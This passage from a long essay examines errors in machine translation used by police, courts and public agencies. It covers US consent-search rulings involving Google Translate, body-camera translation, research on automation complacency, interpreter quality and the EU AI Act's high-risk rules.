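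Nobody knows exactly what he was agreeing to, because the camera recorded the men's voices and the sound of typing, but no one kept the questions Wolting typed or the Spanish on the screen. *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* is reconstructed from Wolting's memory, and he was unsure whether he had written "the car" or "your car". The prosecution had to prove consent, so the missing text counted against it, probably as much as the wrong verb did.

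The prosecutors also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, and the prosecutors said the mistake here was Google's. They added that a person who knows no Spanish can never tell if a translation is accurate, whether it's by software or a live interpreter.

They were right about this, but an interpreter who heard Cruz-Zamora say *¿Cómo?* ("What?") could have asked Wolting what he wanted to know, rephrased the question, and later testified about both versions. Murguia rejected the good-faith argument for a narrower reason. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, and Murguia held that relying on the app was unreasonable when an officer had better options. In his view, an officer could reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or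 a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal.

Gardner's testimony that Google Translate could not take context into account is now out of date. Current systems use far more context, and a chatbot would very probably choose the right verb if told that a police officer wants to search a car. Even with better software, though, Murguia would not have known what was on Wolting's screen.

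### Unused consent forms in Pennsylvania

Jeremy Hoy was the Pennsylvania state trooper mentioned earlier who kept using Google Translate after it had produced nonsense. On 12 December 2018, he stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 for following a lorry too closely. Carmenates said at once that he spoke only Spanish. Hoy replied that they "could make it work", and the two men took turns speaking into Hoy's phone.

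Some of the trouble arose because the app stopped recording when a speaker paused mid-sentence and translated only what it had. It left many of Carmenates's long answers untranslated and reduced others to fragments. Hoy received one answer as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". A large toy bear was lying on top of the luggage, so Carmenates was presumably explaining what he had in the car.

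Hoy had Spanish copies of the state police consent form in his vehicle but didn't offer one. He used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said *sí*. At the time, Carmenates was standing outside in December without a coat, while Hoy sat in the heated patrol car and still held Carmenates's licence. Carmenates took a suitcase out of his car. Hoy then stopped using the app, pointed to a black duffel bag and gestured for Carmenates to open it. Hoy found about 39 pounds of marijuana in the bags.

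Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the bags, and that he did not think he could refuse when Hoy pointed. The app may have translated this question correctly, but Hoy himself chose the word "see", and a perfect translation would have been just as vague. Two people who share a language can clear up a vague question by asking "See what?", but Carmenates had already watched the app lose most of what he said.

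Judges disagreed about whether this was consent. The trial judge excluded the marijuana. In September 2020, a panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed that decision in *Com. v. Carmenates*, holding that the consent was valid. The court withdrew the panel's opinion two months later and reheard the case before nine judges. Its 2021 decision, *Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, written by Judge Dubow, upheld the exclusion.

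Dubow considered it critical that Hoy knew the translations were not always accurate, yet left the forms in his car and chose "see" over a more precise word such as "search". She also thought he acknowledged the language barrier when he switched to pointing. Hoy had testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers that came through the app, and that Carmenates never said he didn't understand a question. Without the recording, the judges would have had only the two men's conflicting accounts.

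### A failed consent and a lawful search

In another Pennsylvania case, the police failed to get valid consent but the court admitted the drugs anyway. On 11 February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad of the state police stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza, also on Interstate 80, for speeding and suspected illegal window tints. They spoke through Google Translate on his phone, which showed each translation and read it aloud.

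The conversation went reasonably well, with some bizarre moments. Ramirez-Mendoza told Conrad that her boyfriend was a truck driver, which was translated as "my boyfriend is a trailer". They sorted this out after some back and forth. Her plan to call him was translated as a plan to "mark" him. Errors from English to Spanish were harder to notice. When Conrad asked whether the police had stopped her since she left California, the Spanish translation apparently meant whether she would "go by" the police.

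Conrad then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app translated "search" as *registrar*, the usual Spanish verb for searching a car and a much better choice than *buscar*. But a linguist from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) translated the app's Spanish back as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." Conrad's "okay?" had made his sentence a request, but the app made it part of a statement. Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh", and Conrad then found a large package of fentanyl. She later testified that she thought he meant he liked to check cars.

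In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), Judge Matthew Brann of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that the driver had not consented. He called Google Translate "a useful tool with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and reasoned that even if it generally works, that does not show it worked when she supposedly agreed. He also criticised Conrad for not checking for a consent form or asking for an interpreter. Conrad never explained why he did not use the drug-sniffing dog in his patrol car before asking for consent.

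Brann would not even accept that *registrar* means "to search", because the prosecutors had offered no evidence of it. They had a transcript by the FBI linguist but did not call her as a witness, and Conrad could not vouch for her Spanish. Requiring such evidence protects people when a translation is wrong, though it may seem pedantic for a word in any Spanish dictionary. It also means that a court can reject a correct machine translation if nobody proves that it is correct.

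The fentanyl remained in evidence because Brann found that Conrad had probable cause and did not need consent. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown Conrad a Mexican driving licence belonging to another woman. The car smelled strongly of air freshener and was registered in someone else's name. She had two phones and only one key, and was driving from California to New York in a few days. Brann thought these other facts might not have been enough without the false licence.

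Some of those facts, including the details of her journey, had come through the app, so Brann relied on some of its output to justify the search, although he did not trust it to convey a request for consent. This can be defended, because a rough account of a journey can support a suspicion even if some words are wrong, and the false licence needed no translation. But a mistranslated answer about a route or a car's owner could help to create probable cause against an innocent driver. Courts would have to examine those answers too, and a driver's lawyer may not think to ask them to.

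In its ruling, the court severely criticized the police but imposed no penalty. An officer who heard only the result would learn that the court had upheld a search that followed a conversation through Google Translate.

### Why similar searches get different results

American lawyers had noticed the question before Brann's ruling. *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reported that it had started to appear in Fourth Amendment cases. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, compared two early decisions for Texas lawyers and called the results mixed. By 2021, Brann could still find only "a handful" of rulings on translation apps and consent. A federal appeals court added an important one in 2025.

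| Case | How the officer asked | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salas Antuna* (Texas, 2017) | *¿Puedo buscar?*, with pointing | The officer also asked in English, and the driver opened the boot | Evidence admitted |
| *Cruz-Zamora* (Kansas, 2018) | Probably *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, with pointing | The driver repeatedly said he did not understand | Evidence excluded |
| *Mendez-Bernal* (Georgia, 2020) | Through a phone app | A certified translation of the conversation showed consent | Evidence admitted |
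| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | A statement using *registrar* | A nod, but no verified translation | No consent, but evidence admitted because of probable cause |
| *Carmenates* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | A request to "see" the luggage | Nonsensical translations, then pointing | Evidence excluded |
| *Ceja-Torres* (Kentucky stop, 2025) | Through Google Translate | The driver said "yes", then argued that the translation was defective | Consent upheld |

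*Salas Antuna* and *Cruz-Zamora* are the most useful cases to compare because the officers used almost the same Spanish words. In the Texas case, the officer first asked in English whether he could search or look and pointed to the boot, and the driver opened it. This suggested that the driver understood, however poor the Spanish was. The judge accepted that the phrase was "legally imprecise" but found it clear enough, and accepted that the officer had acted in good faith. Another court had already found, in *United States v. Leiva*, that *buscar* was enough to convey a request to search.

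Cruz-Zamora did nothing comparable. He got out of the patrol car and stood at the roadside while Wolting searched, but he said he did not know he had a choice. Murguia refused to treat this obedience as consent.

Courts look for similar evidence when no app is involved. Murguia discussed a 2005 Kansas case in which an expert testified that Zhang, a Mandarin-speaking driver, could not understand simple questions in English. Zhang lost because she said in a phone call recorded by the jail that the police had wanted to look in the back of the car and that she had let them.

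In the most recent ruling, *United States v. Ceja-Torres* (25 July 2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a search that arose from a traffic stop in Kentucky. The driver, a Spanish speaker from Mexico, had argued that a state trooper unlawfully prolonged the stop and that any consent resulted from a defective machine translation. Casemine's *Digital Translation and Consent Searches*, a commentary on a legal research site, describes the ruling as expressly approving the use of Google Translate to get consent. The ruling does not approve every such request, because consent depends on the circumstances of each stop.

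In all these cases, the judge had to decide whether a particular person understood and freely agreed, and the accuracy of the translation was only part of the evidence. Counting the rulings for and against translation apps therefore doesn't measure how often the apps fail. A court can find that a driver consented despite a bad translation because he opened the boot, or reject consent despite a good translation because the prosecution did not prove what it meant.

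The outcome can also depend on which judges hear the case. In 2020, one group of judges found valid consent in Carmenates's roadside conversation, but in 2021 a larger group considered the same conversation and did not.

An officer can avoid most of these arguments with a translated consent form, which Brann described as apparently the gold standard when no interpreter is available. The driver reads and signs it, and everyone can check the wording afterwards. But the form has to be translated well. In a 2002 Tennessee case Brann cited, the judge found no consent because mistakes had made the form nonsensical. A form is also little use to someone who cannot read, such as the Brazilian asylum applicant Carlos.

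### A judge who used Google Translate

Judges sometimes use machine translation themselves. In 2017, Dora Irizarry, then chief judge of a federal court in New York, decided a copyright dispute over articles that a local Polish-language newspaper had copied from other publications. Irizarry wrote in a footnote to *Super Express USA Publishing Corp. v. Spring Publishing Corp* that the plaintiffs had filed Polish documents without translating them, so the court had used the free Google Translate "to confirm certain statements" in them.

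She did not list the statements, but she attached the footnote to a sentence on a minor point, whether a media company belonged to a Polish association of authors and publishers. A document signed by the association's president listed the company as a member. She disregarded the article from the company's newspaper anyway, because the association had no right to bring the case. On the main question, she could see that the paired articles used the same or very similar wording without knowing what they meant.

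Using the app for this was much less risky than using it to get consent. Irizarry also disclosed that she had used it, so either side could have objected or supplied a proper translation. Ordering the plaintiffs to file one would still have been safer, particularly as she had already criticised them for leaving translations out. If a judge used the app on a disputed witness statement without disclosing it, the losing side would have no reason to suspect that part of the reasoning depended on software.

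### Live translation in body cameras

Police in the cases above used phones and a laptop, but many American departments are now getting translation in their body cameras. The main supplier is Axon, which the local news site Stocktonia describes as the country's leading distributor of police body cameras. The feature, which Axon piloted in early 2025, translates speech aloud in both directions in more than 50 languages, so the officer does not have to type or pass a phone back and forth.

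Body-camera translation spread quickly in 2026. Police in Norwalk, Connecticut, began a 90-day trial on 12 January, after which the feature would cost the city $82,000 a year, according to *Conn. Police Chief* (2026), a report on a police news site. Stockton, California, has added it to more than 300 cameras, and CBS Sacramento's *Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages* (2026) describes the city as one of the first major cities in the state to do so. Philadelphia adopted it before the football World Cup, when the city expected many foreign visitors, according to 6abc's *Philadelphia police adopt real-time body camera translation ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026). Howard County's sheriff followed in July, according to WCBM's *Howard County Sheriff's Office adds AI translation technology to body-worn cameras* (2026).

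The Delaware State Police launched Axon's real-time translation for body-worn cameras in November to help troopers talk to people who speak other languages, as Peters (2026) reports in *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*. Sanchez (2026) reports in *State troopers use AI translation tech, costs prohibit other departments’ use* that other Delaware departments cannot afford it.

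The departments make a strong case for using machine translation in emergencies. Stockton's police chief, Stanley McFadden, said that officers trying to help someone in distress often had to rely on gestures and assumptions or wait for a translator. Omer Edhah, Stockton's only Arabic-speaking officer, recalled driving across town to translate for colleagues. If a parent is trying to describe a missing child, an imperfect translation now is probably better than waiting half an hour for Edhah. Norwalk's officials also hoped to improve public services and relations with the city's diverse population.

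Officers will also use the same cameras in ordinary stops. *Colorado police officer uses body cam to communicate in Mandarin* (Gunn, 2026) reports that an officer used a camera's translation feature with a driver in August. A traffic stop can begin with a question about a licence and end with a request to search, and the officer can make both requests through the camera. Murguia's distinction between basic questions and consent would be a sensible rule here too. An Axon representative went beyond the emergency argument, telling reporters in Stockton that the tool could remove the need for an interpreter.

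Body cameras could solve at least one problem from the Kansas case, where Wolting's typed questions left no record. A camera that records sound should pick up both the officer's English and the spoken translation, so a linguist could compare them later.

While officers were still being trained to use the software, a Stockton police spokesperson said it had not had any "noticeable issues". That statement is weak evidence of accuracy if few officers know the languages involved. Edhah may be the only person on the force who could notice an error in Arabic. A department could get better evidence by having linguists check a random sample of recordings in each language.

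In a related study, the criminologist Eric Piza and the graduate student Savannah Reid tested how well AI transcribes body camera recordings. The software got most of the text right but struggled to identify the speakers when they took turns, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). Speech translation also depends on transcription, though the study did not test translation. When police use machine translation during a stop, the recording also contains a machine voice that speaks for both people, which could make it harder to work out who said what.

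The same report describes a mistake in Heber City, Utah, where software drafted a police report from a recording with *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. According to the draft, an officer had turned into a frog. Any reader would notice that error, but might miss one that attributed an officer's words to a suspect, because the draft could still seem plausible.

### The stops that leave no ruling

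The search cases are an unusual sample of police conversations. In the four cases that the opinions describe in most detail, including *Salas Antuna*, a driver faced charges and had a reason to challenge the search. In *Cruz-Zamora*, *Carmenates* and *Ramirez-Mendoza*, the judge could also consult a recording. A search that finds nothing normally leads to no charge, so no judge has to decide whether the driver agreed to it.

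Ramirez-Mendoza told Conrad that police in Arizona had already stopped her and searched her car with a dog, and she later confirmed that she had consented. Neither side gave evidence about how the Arizona officers had asked her. They may have spoken Spanish or used a form or an app. She drove on, and that search came up in court only because Conrad found fentanyl in Pennsylvania and prosecutors argued that, after the Arizona search, she must have known what a search was.

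Innocent drivers have little incentive to challenge a search, because excluding evidence helps only people against whom the police found some. They can in principle sue, but the damages may be small, and a driver who misunderstood the request to search may never learn that they could have refused. Most American criminal cases also end in guilty pleas, often before a judge has examined the search.

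An invented example shows this distortion. Suppose officers use a translation app to ask drivers for consent to a search, and 10,000 say yes, 1,000 of whom have misunderstood the question. Officers find drugs in 5% of the cars in each group, which leads to 50 defendants who misunderstood and 450 who understood. If one in five of those who misunderstood challenges the consent, but only one in fifty of those who understood, judges hear 10 challenges from the first group and 9 from the second.

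| | Misunderstood | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who said yes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Drivers found with drugs | 50 | 450 |
| Challenges in court | 10 | 9 |

A lawyer who read all 19 rulings would find real misunderstandings in 10 of them, or more than half, although only a tenth of the drivers had misunderstood. Those 10 would also be only 1% of the 1,000 misunderstandings. Court cases can therefore exaggerate how often the app fails and greatly understate the number of people affected.

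Defendants also have no reason to challenge errors that help them. If an app turns a driver's admission into a harmless remark, the officer lets the driver go. Victims and witnesses are even less likely to appear in these cases. A woman who reports an assault through an app usually has no lawyer, and if the translation makes her account sound confused or trivial, the police may not pursue it. The West Bank arrest became public without a court case only because the police discovered their mistake and a newspaper heard about it.

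## Whether routine use is why errors go unnoticed

An obvious explanation for the unnoticed errors in the asylum and police cases is that officials have grown too used to machine translation. They may use it so often, at work and at home, that it no longer seems special to them. They would then check it less carefully than a new tool and miss mistranslations that a more careful official would have caught. If so, training and warnings that make officials pay attention should prevent many of the errors.

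Wang (2025) comes close to this view in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* and argues that many people are so carried away by the convenience of AI translation that they neglect the risk of errors. Wang's evidence is a set of news reports found through Google, such as those about the Australian government's garbled COVID-19 messages in 2020. Each step of the argument needs separate support. News reports can show that agencies used the tools and that something went wrong, but they are poor evidence of what the staff were thinking.

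### Have officials stopped noticing the tools?

Some of the best evidence that machine translation has become ordinary comes from people who had never used it at work. Vieira asked these respondents to the British survey whether they would consider using it and what might influence their decision. Few refused outright, and many seemed ready to use it for anything. One health worker would "definitely" use it to take patients' medical histories, and someone in legal services would use it for accident reports from foreign drivers. Neither mentioned any risk. Since they had not used the tools at work, their confidence presumably came from everyday life or from what they had heard.

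On the other hand, local reporters covered the arrival of translation in police body cameras as a novelty, and American judges have written at length about what a trooper typed or said into an app. Some British social workers are also uneasy about the tools. One of the eighteen social workers Vieira interviewed described machine translation as a "company whisper" that colleagues passed around without official advice. This person had recently used Google Translate to send a text message, and had then written to a colleague, "I hope it's okay?"

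The news coverage is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the reporters were writing about the purchase of a body camera feature. Google Translate on an officer's own phone has no launch date or price to report. The judges wrote about the app only because defendants had challenged a search. Neither the coverage nor the rulings show much about how the tool seems to an officer who has used it many times. The social worker's message is stronger counter-evidence, since the social worker used the tool and still worried about it. So the first step of the argument is true of many officials, but not all.

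### Does familiarity reduce checking?

Psychologists have studied automation complacency, or reduced checking of a system that usually works, mainly in aviation and control rooms. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research. In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice and step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

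Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. A roadside officer watching the driver, the traffic and the phone is in a similar position. But the volunteers could look at the gauges whenever they liked and could in principle have caught every failure, while an officer who doesn't know Spanish has no comparable way to check the translation.

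People also tend to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had grown used to answering "no" and stopped looking too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, so many of the misses may have been hasty responses by people who had seen the target.

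The rare-target effect matters most for people who know both languages and check machine output. Suppose that better software cuts the share of sentences with a critical error from 10% to 1%, and that the checker's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, as it did in the experiment. Missed errors would fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 sentences. The better software would still be worth having, but it would reduce missed errors about fivefold instead of tenfold. Reading a transcript is a different task from searching an image, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

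More recent studies have found similar behaviour with AI tools. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice on job applications. Recruiters with a better AI spent less effort on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those who knew they had a worse one. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, although they could see the image for themselves. All the radiologists were new to this tool, so the experiment is evidence that people defer to a machine, but not that they defer more as they become familiar with it.

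The people in these studies could all have checked the machine's work. The studies therefore support the second step of the argument when the user is a bilingual officer or a proofreader, but they are at best indirect evidence about an official who knows only one of the languages.

Some regular users of machine translation stay cautious. A trainee pharmacy technician in Vieira's survey used it to greet patients and ask whether they were thirsty, but advised colleagues never to use it for anything that could affect treatment. A cardiac physiologist who used it only when "desperate" made a point of asking patients, through the app, whether they had understood. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, cite research in which health professionals using spoken machine translation said they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations,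 but were satisfied with the quality of the communication in only 54%. Feinberg and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians overestimate their success, but it may equally mean that many clinicians sensed a problem and carried on.

The American troopers similarly doubted the tool in general but accepted its output when it mattered. The one in Kansas admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, and the one in Pennsylvania knew that the translations were not always accurate. Neither would have learned anything new from a warning that machine translation makes mistakes.

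Expecting to answer for the result seems to work better. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to have to justify their performance or accuracy. Most of the social workers Vieira interviewed said they kept machine translation out of formal assessments. One explained that judges always ask how a social worker told the family what was going to happen, and that if the answer is "Google Translate", the family can easily say it did not understand. These social workers were as familiar with the tool as anyone else, but they could imagine a particular person questioning them about it later.

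### Would closer attention catch the errors?

The argument's most serious problem is its last step. The museum experiment described earlier suggests that an official who doesn't know the original language would miss most critical errors even with full attention. On the first day of using the software, a caseworker could read "we were attacked" ten times and find no sign that the applicant had said "I was attacked".

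Familiarity also can't explain why readers miss errors in a text they don't know was machine-translated. The judge in the Afghan woman's case read what looked like an ordinary English document, so it made no difference how often the judge used Google Translate at home.

But an alert official can do more than reread the translation. They can call an interpreter, offer a professionally translated form, ask the question again in simpler words, or keep the original so that a linguist can check it later. None of this requires knowing the other language. One of Vieira's social workers had trouble with Sudanese Arabic because she could find only a standard Arabic option. When she asked something as simple as whether she could visit tomorrow instead, she realised from the reply that the family had not fully understood and that the method was failing, though she could not have said which word was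 wrong.

The doctor treating Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old British boy who later died, needed no language skills to choose between an app and an interpreter. According to Wang, the doctor used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to say that Awaab should go to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner found that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator. Whether or not the app translated the sentence correctly, anyone could have recognised that the family had to understand it.

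Switching to an interpreter can prevent far more errors than careful reading catches, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials hold 1,000 important conversations through an app, and 100 of these contain a critical error. Inattentive officials notice 5 of the errors and attentive ones notice 10, so closer reading catches only 5 more. If attentive officials also switch to an interpreter in 400 of the conversations, and interpreters make a seventh as many critical errors, the errors in those 400 fall from 40 to about 6, so the switch prevents about 34.

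Routine use probably does little to hide mistranslations that a monolingual official could otherwise have seen. It does more harm by leading officials to use machine translation without stopping to consider another method. This matters only when another method is available. A social worker who carried out age assessments at airports once had to use Google Translate because no interpreter was available. Being more alert would not have given her an interpreter, although her team did treat the traveller's answers as provisional and assess the claim further.

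### How silence builds trust

Officials who cannot judge a machine translation can still check whether anyone has complained about it. A lack of complaints is a sensible test of most tools, but not of machine translation, because the people who could recognise an error often have no reason, or no way, to report it.

New York's planning department had this problem with the Chinese webpage mentioned earlier, on which the Chinese Communist Party appeared to have a role in the city's planning decisions. Gothamist's *Google Translate blamed for linking NYC agency with 'Communist Party of China'* (2023) reports that the department learned of the error from a journalist at the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, who had pressed the page's "Translate" button. The page also had links to a history of the party. By then, city agencies had been using Google Translate for fifteen years, and it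 was the default on all their websites.

City officials corrected the page by hand and said such errors were extremely rare. Alina Shen, an organiser with CAAAV, a group for poor and working-class Asian New Yorkers, said all its members had experienced inadequate or inaccurate interpretation, though she was talking about language services in general, not only websites. Officials could still sincerely believe that errors were rare, because people who give up on a confusing page are more likely to tell a neighbour than the planning department.

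The same fault affected "Contact DHS", which in New York means the Department of Homeless Services. The Chinese version told readers to contact the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces federal immigration law. This was probably the more harmful of the two errors. The Communist Party mistranslation was absurd enough to make the news, but an immigrant who needed shelter might have believed this one and decided not to call anyone.

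A short calculation shows how little an absence of complaints proves. Suppose that the responsible office hears about 5% of errors. If 1% of uses contain an error, each use has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of leading to a complaint, and the chance of 100 uses without one is

(1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. If 10% of uses contain an error, the chance is

(1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. The second tool is ten times worse and will have made around ten errors, but the office will more often than not have heard about none of them.

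Suppose the office at first considers the two error rates equally likely. After 100 uses without a complaint, the probability that it has the better tool is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.61), or only about 61%, up from 50%. It would need about 650 uses without a complaint to be 95% sure. If it heard about every error, 31 such uses would be enough.

| Share of errors that the office hears about | No complaint in 100 uses if 1% contain an error | No complaint in 100 uses if 10% contain an error |
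|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 37% | 0.003% |

The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure must vary widely. Thousands of people may read a webpage and any of them can report a mistake, but only two people may hear a question at the roadside, and the one who could spot the mistake may be under arrest. For such conversations, the first row of the table is probably more accurate, and a lack of reported errors is almost no evidence that the translations were correct.

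Routine use makes errors more likely to go unnoticed, even if officials remain as attentive as ever. When no error comes to light, the translation seems to have worked, so officials grow more confident with each use, whether the tool is good or bad. Colleagues then take that confidence as a reason to trust the tool, as with the care worker who saw no reason to avoid machine translation because colleagues had used it. A whole office can come to trust a tool in this way without anyone having compared a translation with its original.

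### Are human interpreters any easier to check?

Courts have a similar problem with human interpreters. CIOL's *Lost in translation* summarises a House of Lords inquiry that reported in March 2025. Official statistics recorded complaints in only 1% of court cases with an interpreter, but interpreters and lawyers described much wider problems, and the inquiry concluded that the complaints process led to under-reporting. Counsel's *Disconnect*, an article in a barristers' magazine, gives one reason. The judge, not the advocates, is responsible for directing the courts service to complain, and when something goes wrong everyone is concentrating on keeping the case on track. Complaints can therefore be rare even when people notice the errors.

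The courts test some of their interpreters. In evidence to the Public Services Committee's *Interpreting and Translation in the Courts Service* (2024), a director of the company that runs these tests for the Ministry of Justice said that its assessors try to observe about 1% of bookings, or some 2,000 a year. They usually sit in the public gallery and do not cover closed courts. An interpreter who fails must take a second test based on a role-play. Other public bodies could buy the same checks through a government contract, but none had done so. The sample is small, but it is still more checking than anyone does of translation apps on officers' phones.

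The best measurements of how often interpreters make mistakes come from medicine. Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recordings of American doctors talking to patients, averaging 78.5 words each and including every "um". In early 2026, a researcher read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, and interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated everything back into English. A clinician who did not know the language, or whether a person or the app had translated it, decided which errors mattered medically.

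| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All (of 84) | 28 (33.3%) | 4 (4.8%) |

One mistranslation turned "every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient would find nothing odd in the result but could take the medicine on the wrong days.

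The difference between the app and the interpreters is large, but the study is small, so one interpreter can dominate the results for a language. The Amharic interpreter, for example, made three of the four serious errors. The interpreters had taken four-week courses and had no national certification, so better-qualified people might have done better still. Some of the errors may also have come from the translation back into English. The study covered only the translation of doctors' speech from English, whereas an asylum interview depends mainly on the translation of the applicant's answers into English.

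Untrained interpreters, such as relatives and bilingual staff, are less reliable than professionals. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review, cites five American studies in which professionals made fewer potentially harmful errors than untrained interpreters or no interpreter. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* reports that raters judged about half of all errors by non-professionals in an emergency department to be important, and cites an earlier study that found 63%. These are shares of errors, not of sentences, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for Google Translate. They are still relevant because the realistic alternative to an app is often a relative. One social worker told Vieira that she much preferred Google Translate, because a relative might turn "tell her to leave my house" into "that's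 fine".

Most of the social workers also had complaints about professional interpreters. One said that interpreters glossed over sexual abuse because the subject was taboo. Another remembered at least two child protection conferences at which the minute-taker spoke the family's language and broke protocol to say that the interpreter was leaving out important information. Vieira also mentions a BBC investigation into the case of an Arabic-speaking woman in Britain. The police temporarily dropped her case after an interpreter made errors that included saying "sexual assault" instead of "rape".

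These stories are evidence against the idea that errors go unnoticed because use is routine. The social workers could not check an interpreter's words any more than an app's, and the omissions were discovered only because a bilingual minute-taker happened to be present. In both situations, the person in charge does not know the language. Interpreters do give more signs of trouble, though. One social worker found it stressful when an interpreter and a client seemed to hold a whole conversation that she could not follow, but she could tell that she was missing something. An interpreter can also admit to not understanding.

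### Cost and shortage

A simpler explanation is that public bodies use machine translation because they cannot find or afford enough interpreters, and that errors go unnoticed because nobody in the room knows both languages. There is plenty of evidence of a shortage in Britain. Legal Futures reports that the national register of public service interpreters shrank from 2,400 people in 2011 to 1,600 in 2023. Around 350 candidates gained the relevant qualification in 2021, but fewer than 100 were predicted to do so in 2023. The Magistrates' Association's *The quality of interpreting and translation services* summarises evidence from magistrates, who described frequent booking failures and interpreters who turned up for the wrong language.

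A shortage of interpreters is a better explanation than habit for the cases of the Brazilian man in Calexico, whose helpers had no other way to speak to him, and the social worker at the airport. It is less convincing where officials had an alternative they did not use. The Pennsylvania trooper had Spanish consent forms in his vehicle, and Awaab Ishak's doctor could have tried a telephone interpreter. Neither alternative depended on finding a rare language specialist. The trooper most likely used machine translation because it was convenient, and a tool is that convenient only once its use is routine.

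Cost and habit are also hard to separate because each strengthens the other. A free tool lets an office put off paying for translation, and after some years without complaints the office has little reason to start. In New York, Councilmember Shahana Hanif had pushed for a new city office to supply interpreters to agencies, but the effort stalled. More than 615,000 Chinese residents lived in the city in 2021, so the planning department could have found people to ask. Paying one competent reader to check the page would have cost very little, but someone at the department would first have had to suspect that it needed checking.

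## How the law decides whether a translation tool needs oversight

The same program can translate the time of a taxi and a witness's account of a murder, so rules for machine translation have to specify when they apply. They can cover certain kinds of system, systems that inform certain decisions, or certain texts. General AI laws and policies mostly take the first two approaches. Laws on criminal procedure and an American health regulation depend more on the text being translated, and they are stricter about translation.

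### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. A stand-alone system can be high-risk in eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses within each area, and a system counts as high-risk only if its provider, the company or public body that develops it, intends it for one of those uses.

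In asylum, the list covers systems that help authorities examine applications, including by assessing whether evidence is reliable. In policing, it covers lie detectors, profiling, and systems that evaluate evidence or assess who is likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one. In the courts, it covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. None of these entries mentions translation. A product built to translate asylum statements could fall under the asylum entry because it helps officials examine a claim. An app that translates an officer's questions at the roadside does not obviously match any of the policing entries, even if much depends on the answers.

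Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This leaves out much everyday use. Google offers Google Translate to everyone for almost any purpose, so a caseworker who opens it in a browser is probably not using a system "intended" for examining asylum claims.

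The answer might change if an asylum authority formally adopted a general tool for its casework. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. The original company must then help it with documents and technical access, unless the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, according to the amended article in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In that case, the authority would be responsible for software it had no means of inspecting.

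High-risk status would bring some protection. The provider would have to test the system's accuracy and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The authority would have to put competent people in charge of that oversight and tell applicants that it was using the system. But the Act does not explicitly require the overseer to know both languages, so an official who knows no Pashto could be formally responsible for a Pashto translation.

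### The exemption for preparatory tasks

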